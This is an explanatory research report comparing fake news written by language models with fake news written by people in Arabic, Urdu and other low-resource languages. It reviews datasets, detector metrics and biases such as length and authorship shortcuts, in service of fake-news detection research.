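# Machine-written fake news in Arabic and other low-resource languages, compared with fake news written by people

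## What is being compared: fake news, its authors and the languages

Fake news is false or misleading content that someone presents as news in order to deceive. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a plausible news article in seconds in dozens of languages, including Arabic and Urdu. A fake, meaning a fabricated news text, is human-written if a person composed it and machine-written if a language model composed or reworded it. Researchers have begun to compare the two kinds, mostly in English, and they use the basic terms in conflicting ways.

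### What counts as fake news

*Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages* (Wang, Zhang and Rajtmajer, 2024) adopts a widely used 2018 definition of fake news as fabricated information that looks like news but lacks a newsroom's process and purpose. *Fake news detection* (Albtoush et al., 2025), a review with special attention to Arabic, stresses the aim of misleading the reader. It also lists satire as a type of fake news, although satirists want to amuse. The definition used in this report excludes satire.

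Researchers also define related terms differently. In *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, Erdocia and Walsh (2026) define misinformation as false content that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation as the deliberate kind. Wang and colleagues use "misinformation" only for falsehoods that somebody created on purpose, regardless of who shares them later, so their term covers fake news, which Erdocia and Walsh would call disinformation.

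Defining fake news by intent is harder when a language model writes the text, because the intent to deceive belongs to whoever requests or publishes it. If a model invents a detail while summarising a report, researchers call the error a hallucination, and it becomes fake news when somebody knowingly publishes it as fact. People who compile datasets can rarely observe intent anyway, so they usually rely on a fact-checker's verdict or a website's reputation. The label "fake" in a dataset therefore often means little more than "false, and in the form of news".

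### Who wrote it, and is it true?

Authorship detection means deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text, and veracity detection means deciding whether the text is true. The two answers combine into four classes. The examples here are invented and assume that a town library is extending its hours.

| Class | How the text came about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human true | A reporter visits the library and writes up the news. | "The library will open on Fridays from March." |
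| Human fake | A blogger who wants clicks makes up a story. | "The library will charge visitors for every page they read." |
| Machine true | A newsroom has a model rewrite the library's announcement. | "Starting in March, readers can also visit the library on Fridays." |
| Machine fake | The blogger has a model write up the invented fee. | "In a move that surprised residents, the library has announced a per-page reading fee." |

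Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, use these four classes in English. They point out that much earlier research treated every machine-written article as fake. That was defensible when few honest publishers used language models, but reputable news agencies now draft and polish articles with them.

One of their experiments shows how badly the confusion can mislead a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples to sort new texts into classes). The experiment used English celebrity news, with ChatGPT as the machine author. When all the true training articles were machine-written and all the fakes were human-written, the classifier caught only 4.41% of machine-written fakes, apparently because it had learned to treat machine writing as a sign that an article was true. When machine-written fakes made up a third of the fake training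 examples, it caught 98.04%.

The opposite bias is more common. In many synthetic test sets, a model wrote every false item and a person wrote every true one, so a program can score well on "truth" just by recognising which items are machine-written. *Lost in Speech* (2026), a study of false content in speech and transcripts, adds 290 items that the Kazakh site factcheck.kz had found false (225 in Russian and 65 in Kazakh) and pairs them with true articles by human writers. This removes most of the shortcut but probably not all of it, because finding a story false doesn't establish that a person wrote it.

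Fake news can be partly human and partly machine-written. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword existing Urdu stories, so the falsehoods in their machine-written fakes came from people. Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues (2026), in *BLUFF*, a multilingual test collection, put machine translations and mixed human-machine texts in separate classes. A model that rewords a fake story keeps the human lie, while a model that starts from only an instruction also supplies the details, so findings about one kind of fake may not hold for the other.

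### Is Arabic a low-resource language?

A low-resource language has little text, labelled data or software for training and testing language technology. Labelled data is text that somebody has marked with the right answer, such as "true" or "fake". Erdocia and Walsh say that roughly 90% of the world's 7,000 or more living languages are low-resource. They add that the term describes the resources a language has received, not how many people speak it.

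Nobody has settled where the line runs. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, analysed 150 papers on such languages and found that authors appealed to four different kinds of shortage:

- political and economic support
- people and digital access
- existing data, tools and linguistic descriptions
- speakers' own say over the technology

Missing labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%. A language with many speakers can still be low-resource. One of the papers describes Quechua, which has millions of speakers, as lacking what developers need to build good systems.

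Arabic has far more speakers than that, with estimates from about 300 million to over 420 million, and it has been classed as both high-resource and low-resource. The high-resource label goes back to *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted languages into six classes by counting labelled datasets in two large catalogues and, as a stand-in for raw text, Wikipedia pages. The bottom class holds 2,191 languages and the top class seven. Wang and colleagues, who follow this scheme, name Arabic among their seven high-resource languages and leave out systems built only for those languages. They therefore count Arabic as high-resource in their finding that 83% of papers on misinformation detection dealt with a single high-resource language. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) also lists Arabic as high-resource.

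Other researchers have called Arabic low-resource. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) objects to using the word for languages with millions of speakers and advises researchers to gather the data.

Those who call Arabic well resourced and those who call it low-resource are mostly counting different things. Arabic has plenty of raw text, but Albtoush et al. report a scarcity of labelled datasets for detecting fake news in it. Resources are also uneven across varieties of Arabic. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) counted which varieties the abstracts of research papers mention: 1,553 for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, against 28 for Yemeni, 20 for Sudanese and one for Hejazi, a dialect of western Saudi Arabia. Ranking "Arabic" as well resourced therefore in effect means ranking the formal standard. For fake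 news, it seems fairest to describe the standard as rich in text but poor in labelled examples, and most dialects as poor in both.

### Features of Arabic that affect the comparison

Modern Standard Arabic is the language of news, education and official documents across the Arab countries. In daily life people speak regional dialects such as Egyptian, Levantine or Gulf Arabic, and they often write them on social media. The dialects differ widely from the standard. For example, "What do you want?" is *mādhā turīd* in the standard, *ʿāyiz ēh* in Egyptian and *shū biddak* in Levantine. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of one research programme, reports that resources for the standard carried over to the dialects much less well than the team had initially expected. *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025)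 likewise reports that systems which work on the standard often fail on dialect. We therefore can't assume that a result from newspaper-style Arabic also holds for Egyptian Facebook posts.

Dialects also have no standard spelling. *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), a paper on translation into Arabic dialects, notes that one word can therefore have several valid forms. An Egyptian, for example, may write "I don't know" as معرفش or ماعرفش. Odd spelling in dialectal Arabic is therefore weak evidence of a careless human author, though it might suggest one in English.

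Arabic letters record consonants and long vowels. Small marks above and below the letters, called diacritics, show the short vowels, and newspapers normally leave most of them out. Without marks, كتب can be *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kutub* ("books") or *kutiba* ("it was written"), and readers work out which from context. If a model adds marks where journalists would not, they can help show that a machine wrote the text. But the marks may also just reflect one publisher's habits, and software that strips all marks before analysis removes this evidence.

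Finally, a single written word in Arabic can express what takes several words in English. *Wa-sa-yaktubūnahā*, for example, means "and they will write it". Each verb therefore has many forms, most of them rare in any given collection, which makes counts of individual words less reliable. For the same reason, average word or sentence lengths from English studies do not apply to Arabic. Albtoush et al. cite this rich word structure, the dialects and their spelling as reasons why detection by linguistic features has limits in Arabic.

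### How a model writes and how a classifier sorts

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model learns these probabilities by training on enormous amounts of text, and further training makes it follow instructions. This basic loop doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so the same process produces both true and false articles.

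General models such as GPT-4o write Arabic and many other languages. Some developers have built models with Arabic as a main focus. The Abu Dhabi company Inception and its partners first released Jais in 2023. They trained it on Arabic and a larger amount of English, to make up for the shortage of Arabic text. ALLaM began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body. Its developers built several versions by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic and English.

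The usual classifiers are a different kind of program. XLM-RoBERTa, from researchers at Facebook, covers about 100 languages, and ARBERT, from the University of British Columbia, covers Arabic, mainly the formal standard. Both process a passage as a whole instead of left to right. Their developers first trained them to fill in hidden words, which needs no labels. Researchers then fine-tune such a program into a detector by training it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples.

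Ali and colleagues give a typical recipe for XLM-RoBERTa on Urdu news. They used 60% of the texts for training, 20% for choosing the best version and 20% for the final test. The program splits each text into tokens and computes a score *z* for each of the four classes. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The program predicts the class it calculates to be most probable. During training, its internal numbers are adjusted slightly after each wrong or uncertain prediction, and the researchers ran through the training texts ten times. They also tried two separate classifiers, one for authorship and one for whether the text is true, and combined the two results.

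### Measuring a detector

Suppose a newsroom runs a detector on 1,000 texts, of which 100 are machine-written fakes.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written fake | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Any other text | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved the flag: 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of the fakes that the detector caught: 80 of 100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

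F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.73 here. The false positive rate is the share of other texts that the detector wrongly flags: 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, would be 94%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%. Many studies, including the one by Lucas and colleagues, report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. In this example macro-F1 is 0.85, well above the F1 of 0.73 for the fakes alone, so it matters which of the two a paper reports.

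Precision also depends on how common the fakes are. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts were machine-written fakes, the same detector would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 44 others. Its recall and false positive rate would stay the same, but its precision would fall to about 15%. Test sets often contain equal numbers of each class, which is almost certainly not true of a newsroom's inbox.

### What each kind of study can show

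Matched collections, such as the Urdu one, contain human and machine versions of the same or similar stories. Because the topic stays the same, a difference between the versions probably comes from the author. But it may be specific to one model and one set of instructions, and people who spread fake news may work quite differently.

Stylometry, which measures writing style through word counts, lengths and grammatical patterns, can show what differs between texts and by how much. To find out whether people notice the differences, researchers need experiments with readers. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024), for instance, compared how well people and language models detect fake news that humans and models had written together. Experiments can also measure belief and willingness to share, which text analysis alone cannot. However, participants who know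 they are judging news probably read more suspiciously than someone scrolling on a phone.

Detector tests show whether software can separate the classes, and how well it still does so when the language, genre or model changes, which researchers call transfer. *MULTITuDE* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on 74,081 texts in 11 languages, including Arabic, written by people and eight models. A high score means that the detector found some usable difference, but that difference may be trivial. For example, some of GPT-4o's first Urdu rewrites opened with a polite offer to help, and a classifier could have learned to detect only that.

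Field observation is the only approach that examines what actually circulates, but it also makes authorship hardest to establish, because texts found online seldom come with a record of who or what wrote them. Investigators can look for slips, such as a chatbot's reply left in the copy, or run a detector over large numbers of posts. When machine-written fakes are rare, false positives can seriously distort the detector's results. With a false positive rate of 4.4%, it would report machine-written fakes even on a platform that had none.

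## Collections that place human and machine fakes side by side

Few matched collections of human and machine fakes exist outside English. One Arabic collection of newspaper articles contains both kinds, and one team has extended four existing Urdu datasets to cover both. In an older Arabic project, researchers produced artificial fakes before chatbots could write them.

### Altering true Arabic stories one word at a time

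In *Machine Generation and Detection of Arabic Manipulated and Fake News* (2020), Nagoudi, Elmadany and colleagues wanted to train fake-news detectors but had plenty of true news and too few fakes. They gathered 5,187,957 articles from 50 newspapers, most of them in Arab countries, and named the collection AraNews. They assumed the articles were true without checking them. Then they wrote a program that altered true sentences by changing single words.

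The program first labels each word's part of speech. It can then change six kinds of word: proper names, numbers, ordinals such as "third", comparatives, other adjectives and negations. It deletes negations and swaps numbers for random ones. It replaces the other kinds with similar words from a word-embedding model, which stores each word as a list of 300 numbers learned from the words that usually surround it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so the nearest neighbours of "Barcelona" are Madrid, Milan, Paris, Valencia and Manchester. "Mahrez moves to Barcelona for $120 million" can become "Mahrez moves to Madrid for $120 million". The program can make 75 versions of that sentence by changing the player, the club and the sum.

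Arabic needs an extra step, because it attaches short words such as "to" and "and" to the next word. The neighbours of باكستان ("Pakistan") include لباكستان ("to Pakistan"), which would be useless as a replacement. The program therefore measures how similar the spellings are:

similarity = 2 × matching letters / total letters in both words

In Arabic, "Pakistan" has seven letters and "to Pakistan" has the same seven plus one more, so 14 of the 15 letters in the two words match, a similarity of 93%. "Bangladesh" shares only two letters with "Pakistan" in the same order and scores about 27%. The program rejects candidates above 50% and picks "Bangladesh".

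An altered sentence can still be true, as when the program replaces "Egypt" with *al-Mahrousa*, another name for the country. To see how often the meaning changed, two native speakers with doctorates compared 155 altered sentences, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, with the originals. They judged 70.32% of the altered sentences to be false.

| Word changed | Altered sentences judged false |
|---|---|
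| Proper name | 83.33% |
| Ordinal number | 78.85% |
| Negation (deleted) | 76.56% |
| Number | 76.32% |
| Comparative adjective | 58.33% |
| Other adjective | 48.15% |

Each row is based on only 19 to 32 sentences, so the exact percentages are not reliable. The pattern makes sense, though, because replacing a name usually changes the claim, while the nearest neighbour of an adjective is often a synonym.

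Before making these comparisons, the same two people had seen the altered sentences mixed with 145 untouched ones and had labelled each as human or machine. They agreed with each other on 97.93% of the untouched sentences and 94.67% of the altered ones. These figures don't measure accuracy, because two judges who both miss an altered sentence also agree. The published examples suggest that the judges missed some changes, such as one that moved a union of Muslim scholars from Iraq to Jordan. In another pair, the versions differed only in whether a saint's name referred to the Child Jesus or the Adolescent Jesus, and both judges recognised the machine's version. The study doesn't report how many altered sentences the judges caught, so it gives no detection rate for Arabic speakers.

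Nagoudi and colleagues also tested whether the altered sentences helped train a detector. They used a separate Arabic collection of news headlines that people had rewritten, some to keep the original meaning and some to contradict it. The best classifier trained only on that collection reached a macro-F1 of 67.21%, compared with 52.71% for one trained only on the altered sentences. Training on both raised the best score to 70.06%.

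That improvement is small. Accuracy rose from 72.15% to 74.12% on a test set of about 455 sentences, which is roughly nine more correct answers. The gain also depended on the source of the altered sentences. When the team added sentences from an older news archive instead of AraNews, the same classifier's score fell to 62.86%. Altered news can apparently help a little when human fakes are scarce, but adding more of it doesn't always improve results.

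These sentences aren't machine-written fakes in the sense used here, because a person wrote almost every word and no language model composed or reworded them. Later papers don't always make this distinction. *ArabFake* (Shehata, Al-Suqri and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that reached 91.4% accuracy on "fake news" from AraNews. Since Nagoudi and colleagues assumed that the original AraNews articles were true, the fakes were presumably altered copies. If so, the detector may mainly have learned to detect words that don't fit their sentence.

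### Real, human-fake and GPT-fake articles in Arabic

*Arabic Fake News Dataset Development* (Himdi, Zamzami and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct Arabic comparison. People and a GPT model both wrote fake articles for it, under what the abstract calls strict guidelines. *ALHD* (Khairallah and Zubiaga, 2025), a later paper on detecting machine-written Arabic, describes the dataset as about 1,500 articles in Modern Standard Arabic, built from the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The articles cover subjects such as politics, economics, health and sport, and are classed as real, human fake or GPT fake. *ALHD* lists the GPT version as unspecified, which makes it hard to relate the results to any particular model.

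Himdi and colleagues first asked people to tell the real articles from the fakes. According to the abstract, participants identified roughly half of the fake articles "from humans or GPT". The researchers conclude there that GPT can write fake news that closely resembles fake news written by people.

Whether someone who catches half of the fakes is just guessing depends on how many real articles they also flag. Suppose a reader sees 100 real and 100 fake articles and correctly flags 50 of the fakes. If the reader also flags 50 real articles, the flags are no better than chance. If the reader flags only 10 real articles, five out of every six flags are right, and the reader is cautious but fairly good. The abstract reports only the share of fakes that people caught, so we can't tell which case applies.

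It also gives a single figure for human and GPT fakes combined, so readers may have caught half of each kind, or many more of one than the other. The result shows that Arabic readers missed a lot of fakes in this test, but not whether GPT or people deceived them more often.

Himdi and colleagues then tested software on the task. Their best classifier, the Arabic language model ARBERT, was 78% accurate. It is unclear from the abstract whether ARBERT had to pick one of the three classes or only separate real news from fake. If the classes were equal in size, random guessing would score 33% on the first task, and calling everything fake would score 67% on the second.

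The collection also has no true articles by GPT, so ARBERT may have caught the GPT fakes just by recognising GPT's style.

Another Arabic collection leaves out human fakes instead. *Constructing an Arabic Deepfake Detection Dataset from Government Sources and LLM-Generated Text* (Aljaloud, Sunba and Helmy, 2026) pairs authentic government news with articles by language models. The paper's classifier reached 84.3% accuracy on unseen articles and 77.3% on posts from X. The abstract uses "deepfake" to mean only that a text is AI-generated, so these scores measure how well the classifier detects machine authorship, not whether it can recognise false news.

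### Four classes in Urdu

Among the languages relevant to this report, Urdu has the fullest comparison. Ali and colleagues took four existing datasets of true and fake news and had GPT-4o reword every item. Each reworded item kept its original label, which produced four classes: human-written true, human-written fake, machine-reworded true and machine-reworded fake.

The original fakes came from very different places.

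| Dataset | Items before rewording | Source of the human fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Ax-to-Grind Urdu | 10,083, mostly headlines | Two controversial news websites, plus crowdsourcing |
| 2: UFN2023 | 4,097, mostly headlines | English fakes in Urdu translation, plus some from one of those websites |
| 3: UFN Augmented Corpus | 2,000 articles | English fakes put through Google Translate and checked by people |
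| 4: Bend the Truth | 1,300 articles | Journalists who rewrote true Urdu articles with false content |

The "human" label is least reliable in Dataset 3, where the true articles also went through Google Translate. A classifier that separates human from machine texts there may be separating one program's Urdu from another's, which could partly explain why Dataset 3 produced the highest scores. Dataset 4 is the best test of human against machine writing because professional journalists wrote its fakes directly in Urdu and tried to keep a normal news style. It also dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

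Rewording sounds like a safe operation, but GPT-4o made mistakes that could have ruined the labels. Three native speakers checked 1,008 reworded items from Dataset 1 and found small discrepancies in 9%, usually because the model had added context. The team then looked for items whose length had changed by 20%, and found 712 with problems:

- In 403, GPT-4o had added information that the original didn't contain.
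- In 209, it had asked for the article instead of rewording it.
- In 100, it had put a chatty introduction before the text.

The added information matters most because a true story is no longer entirely true once GPT-4o adds an invented detail, yet it is still labelled true. Ali and colleagues changed their instructions to forbid additions, and reworded the faulty items again. They used the new instructions for the other three datasets from the start. People then compared every machine-written true item with its original and corrected small faults.

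The team also set aside the test items before any rewording. Otherwise a classifier might have trained on a journalist's article, been tested on GPT-4o's version of the same story, and scored well by recognizing the story.

Ali and colleagues first trained a single XLM-RoBERTa classifier to choose among the four classes. It did worse on machine-written texts than on human ones in nearly every case. They therefore split the task between two classifiers, one for authorship and one for truth. The table gives F1 scores for human-written and machine-written fakes.

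| Dataset | Human fakes, single classifier | Human fakes, split task | Machine fakes, single classifier | Machine fakes, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The gap between scores on human and machine fakes is largest in Dataset 4. The single classifier scored 0.76 on the journalists' fakes but only 0.58 on GPT-4o's versions of them. Splitting the task raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.74, which narrowed the gap from 0.18 to 0.11.

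A machine fake counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it as both false and machine-written. Labelling it "human fake" is an error, even though the classifier has correctly identified the text as false. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-4o made the lies more convincing. The single classifier also scored lower on machine-written true articles (0.65) than on human-written ones (0.73), so its difficulty with GPT-4o's texts was not limited to the fakes.

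Splitting probably helps partly because each class has more training examples. With 60% of Dataset 4 used for training, the single classifier had about 330 machine-written fakes to learn from. The separate authorship classifier could use all of the roughly 780 machine-written texts, true and fake.

The authorship classifier can also train on texts that nobody has checked for truth. For Dataset 1, Ali and colleagues added Urdu examples from *M4* (2023), a multilingual collection for authorship detection. The Urdu part contains articles from four Pakistani news agencies and versions that language models wrote from the headlines. The extra data improved the authorship classifier's accuracy by 3% and the combined system's by 4%. Adding such data is useful for any language with little labelled data, because ordinary news and machine-written articles are much easier to collect than verified fakes.

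### When length gives the answer away

In the Urdu Dataset 1, the human-written fake items averaged 58.7 words and the human-written true items 19.2, not counting very common words. A classifier could therefore do quite well on that dataset by labeling long items fake, without learning anything about lies.

| Dataset | Human fake | Human true | Machine fake | Machine true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7 | 19.2 | 61.2 | 20.1 |
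| 2 | 105.6 | 34.3 | 110.2 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 645.0 | 516.1 | 602.2 | 499.4 |
| 4 | 134.1 | 198.0 | 101.3 | 211.6 |

*Average length in tokens*

Ali and colleagues discovered the problem when they trained the split system on Dataset 1 and tested it on the full articles in Datasets 3 and 4, nearly all of which it labeled fake. A true article in Dataset 3 averages 516 tokens, far longer than a typical headline of either kind in Dataset 1, so a classifier that treats length as a sign of falsehood will label it fake.

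In the same test, the system mostly mislabelled "human true" as "human fake" and "machine true" as "machine fake", so it still recognised the author but got the truth wrong. Length couldn't help it identify the author in Dataset 1, because GPT-4o's versions were about as long as the originals. But for the same reason, the rewording copied the difference in length between true and fake items into the machine-written half. Matching each human text with a machine version makes the comparison of authors fairer, but it doesn't fix a bad comparison of true and fake news.

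Classifiers trained on full articles also failed on headlines. The classifier trained on Dataset 3 labelled all the human-written true headlines as machine-written. The one trained on Dataset 4 gave answers that looked almost random, and Ali and colleagues suggest that this dataset may have been too small.

They also say that true and fake articles have similar lengths in the two long datasets, but their averages support this only for Dataset 3. In Dataset 4, the best of the four, the true human articles are about 50% longer than the fakes, and the true machine-written articles are twice as long as the machine fakes. A classifier trained on Dataset 4 could therefore learn that short articles are fake, which is the opposite of what it would learn from Dataset 1. GPT-4o's fakes in Dataset 4 are also about a quarter shorter on average than the journalists' originals, so length may also hint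 at whether a person or a machine wrote an article.

A simple check is to train a classifier on length alone. If it scores nearly as well as the full system, there is little evidence that the full system detects anything beyond length. Researchers can also select true and fake items of similar length, or cut them to the same number of words before training. Any new Arabic collection would need the same check, since its real and fake articles may well come from sources with different writing habits.

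### Why detectors came to treat machine writing as false

Besides length, which is part of a text's form, detectors can use authorship as a shortcut, as research on English had already found. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) started with human-written celebrity and political news and had ChatGPT write a counterpart for each fake. They then trained ten fake-news detectors on celebrity articles. Half of these articles were true and written by people, a quarter were human-written fakes, and a quarter were machine-written fakes.

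On new celebrity articles, the detectors caught 97.9% to 99.9% of the machine fakes but only 56.4% to 78.0% of the human ones. On political news, which was not in their training data, they caught at least 98.9% of the machine fakes and 29.9% to 68.0% of the human ones.

The detectors had largely learned to treat machine writing as a sign of falsehood, so their results are not evidence that ChatGPT is bad at lying. Su, Zhuo and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT reword true articles. On celebrity news, the detectors classified 80% to 93% of the human-written true articles as true, but only 24% to 58% of the reworded ones.

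They had learned to do so because every machine-written article in their training data was fake. Two-thirds of the human-written articles were true, so guessing that a human-written article was true was also usually correct. *Facts and fabrications* (2024), an account of this research from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers worked, describes these as two separate biases, one against machine-written news and one in favour of human-written news.

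As a remedy, Su, Zhuo and colleagues added reworded true articles to the training data. On celebrity news, the detectors then correctly labelled between 89% and 95% of the machine-written true articles as true. Their detection rate for human fakes also rose by about 6 to 13 percentage points. The results were less even on political news, where one detector became slightly worse at catching human fakes.

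Whether a detector is biased against human or machine writing depends on how authorship and truth are linked in its training data. In Su, Cardie and Nakov's follow-up study with all four classes, people wrote half of the true articles and machines wrote the other half. When all the fakes in training came from people, the detector caught 79.93% of human fakes and 20.44% of machine fakes. When they all came from ChatGPT, it caught 26.19% of human fakes.

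A balanced collection with four classes removes that link. If half of the human texts and half of the machine texts are fake, knowing the author doesn't help decide whether a text is true, and a detector that relies on authorship alone will score 50%. The Urdu collection also pairs every human item with a machine version that has the same label, so the human and machine texts contain the same proportion of fakes even when true and fake items aren't equally common, as in Dataset 4.

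Using four classes also shows which kinds of articles a detector gets wrong. For example, a detector might label as fake every true article that a newsroom has polished with a language model. A single accuracy figure for "fake news" can hide this error, while separate scores for machine true and machine fake articles reveal it.

But balance doesn't remove every difficulty. The length shortcut remained in the Urdu data because it has nothing to do with authorship. Even when Su, Cardie and Nakov balanced the training data, their detector was still most accurate on machine fakes and least accurate on human-written true articles. They found that training only on human-written true and fake news gave more even results, and they recommend it when nobody knows how much of the incoming news is machine-written. This method could help in languages with few machine-written examples, since it doesn't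 need any for training.

Other English results make that advice less certain. *MegaFake* (2024), a collection of true and fake news written by language models, reports large drops in performance when a detector trained on human fakes is tested on machine fakes, and vice versa. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025), a study of reworded fakes, cites research suggesting, contrary to the finding of Su, Zhuo and colleagues, that machine-written misinformation can be harder for both people and software to detect than a human version with the same meaning. These disagreements may come from different models, instructions and training sets. A rule about which fakes are easier to detect in English may not carry over to Arabic.

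Human fakes scored higher than machine fakes in all four Urdu datasets, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the English results, because the two studies measured different things. Su, Zhuo and colleagues counted a machine fake as caught if the detector called it fake. Ali and colleagues also required the detector to name the author.

### What exists in other languages

Outside Arabic and Urdu, most collections answer one of the two questions, either who wrote the text or whether it is true.

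Work on Bangla has focused on whether news is true. *From Scarcity to Capability* (2025) presents BanFakeNews-2.0, with 47,000 authentic and 13,000 fake news items that the team collected and checked by hand, but it doesn't separate fakes written by people from those written by machines. *BanMANI* (Kamruzzaman, Shovon and Kim, 2023) addresses the narrower question of whether a Bangla social media post misrepresents a particular news article. Its labels describe only that relation, so it doesn't compare human and machine fakes either.

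The Persian and Hausa collections distinguish human from machine writing but have no separate class for fake news. *Crafting Tomorrow's Headlines* (2024) contains equal amounts of human and machine-written news in Persian, Turkish, Hungarian and English. Some of the Persian articles were written by a version of Meta's Llama that the researchers had trained further on 6,000 Persian news items. *Who Wrote This?* (2025) pairs 2,586 Hausa news articles with versions that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote from the headlines. The researchers gave the model each article's word count so that the two versions would be about the same length, which avoids one of the faults of the Urdu data.

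| Source | Language | Labels true and fake | Labels human and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himdi and colleagues | Arabic | Yes | Yes, but only for fakes |
| Ali and colleagues | Urdu | Yes | Yes |
| *From Scarcity to Capability* | Bangla | Yes | No |
| *Crafting Tomorrow's Headlines* | Persian and three others | No | Yes |
| *Who Wrote This?* | Hausa | No | Yes |

Some of these projects, such as the Hausa collection, are close to a full comparison. Researchers could add verified Hausa fakes and have the same model reword them. Finding the fakes would be the hard part, because somebody has to check each one.

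M4's Bulgarian data comes closer to a side-by-side collection. Its human-written part mixes 3,000 real and fake news articles, and language models wrote new articles from their titles. But a model given the title of a fake article might repeat the false claim, add new ones or even correct it, so someone would have to check the machine-written articles separately before comparing them with the human fakes.

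Swahili and Amharic appear to have no dedicated collection that matches human-written fakes with machine-written ones. The multilingual collection BLUFF is much broader. Its title, as cited in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, refers to false and synthetic content in 58 low-resource languages.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tests whether language models will write false articles on request. It uses 440 requests based on false claims that had circulated in eight places, including Iran, Pakistan and the Arab countries. Each request is written in eight languages, among them Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, so researchers could compare how a model handles the same claim in Arabic and in English. The project covers only machine-written fakes, but if researchers also found the human-written stories that first spread the claims, they could compare those with the model's versions.

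### Rewording a lie or inventing one

Two collections of machine fakes may measure different things if the models were given different tasks, even if every label is correct. Suppose a person writes a false story that a city will close its main bridge for a year. A model that rewords the story keeps those details but changes the sentences. If readers believe the new version more, the wording is probably the reason.

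If the model has to invent a false story about the same city, it may produce a more believable lie, such as a month of night closures, and add a quotation from an engineer who doesn't exist. If readers believe this story more, the reason could be the smoother prose, the more modest claim or the invented engineer. A single result can't separate the effect of the content from that of the wording.

The Urdu collection tests rewording, so it can show whether GPT-4o's Urdu differs from a journalist's when both tell the same false story, but not whether GPT-4o would invent better false stories. In the Arabic collection by Himdi and colleagues, GPT composed the fake articles, which suggests that their content may also differ from that of human-written fakes, though it is unclear from the abstract how much of each story the model received.

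Su, Zhuo and colleagues used a method between the two. They gave ChatGPT the headline and a short description of a fake article written by a person, and asked it to write the rest. The central lie came from a person, while the model added many of the details. The researchers compared this method with simply asking ChatGPT for a fake article, using MAUVE, a score that is higher when the overall patterns of two sets of texts are more similar. Compared with human fakes, the articles from the simple request scored 3.1% for political news and 1.2% for celebrity news. Those based on a headline and description scored 72.5% and 71.8%.

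The same model can appear very different from human writers or fairly similar to them, depending on its instructions. A study that uses only a crude request may exaggerate the difference, because a person who seriously wants to deceive readers would probably take more trouble. Results from ChatGPT in 2023 or GPT-4o in 2024 may not hold for newer models.

Journalists who write fakes for a research project are skilled, and we know a person wrote each fake, but they may not write like people who spread fake news for money or political gain. Fakes from real websites are more natural, but it is less certain that people wrote them. Dataset 1 appeared in early 2024, so some of its "human" headlines could have been machine-written.

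A better design would separate wording from content by having people and models reword each other's lies.

| | A person writes the final text | A model writes the final text |
|---|---|---|
| A person invents the lie | Journalist's own fake | Model rewords the journalist's fake |
| A model invents the lie | Journalist rewords the model's fake | Model's own fake |

Comparing texts along a row tests different wordings of the same lie, and comparing them down a column tests different lies from the same kind of writer. The Urdu collection fills the top row. None of the other collections has the lower left cell, although MBZUAI's account mentions machine text that a person has made more human as a form that detectors may have to handle. With a few hundred Arabic stories written in all four ways, similar in length and matched with a set of true articles, researchers could answer questions that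 a much larger collection of unmatched fakes would leave open.

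## Measured differences in style

Some researchers have compared the style of true and false Arabic news written by people. Others have compared human and machine writing in Arabic, mostly in academic abstracts and reviews, without checking whether the texts were true. Most direct comparisons of fake news written by people and by machines use English texts, and their results conflict on basic points such as which kind is more emotional.

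### Human-written fakes and real news in Arabic

The most detailed figures come from *Arabic Fake News Detection Based on Textual Analysis* (Himdi, Weir and colleagues, 2022), an earlier project than the Okaz collection. The researchers took the first two paragraphs of Saudi, Egyptian and Jordanian news articles about the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. University students, staff and online freelancers then rewrote each excerpt with false details. The writers had to use Modern Standard Arabic, keep roughly the original length and avoid absurd claims, such as pilgrims performing the Hajj on the moon. Two media students and a journalist checked the results, which left 549 pairs of original and rewritten excerpts.

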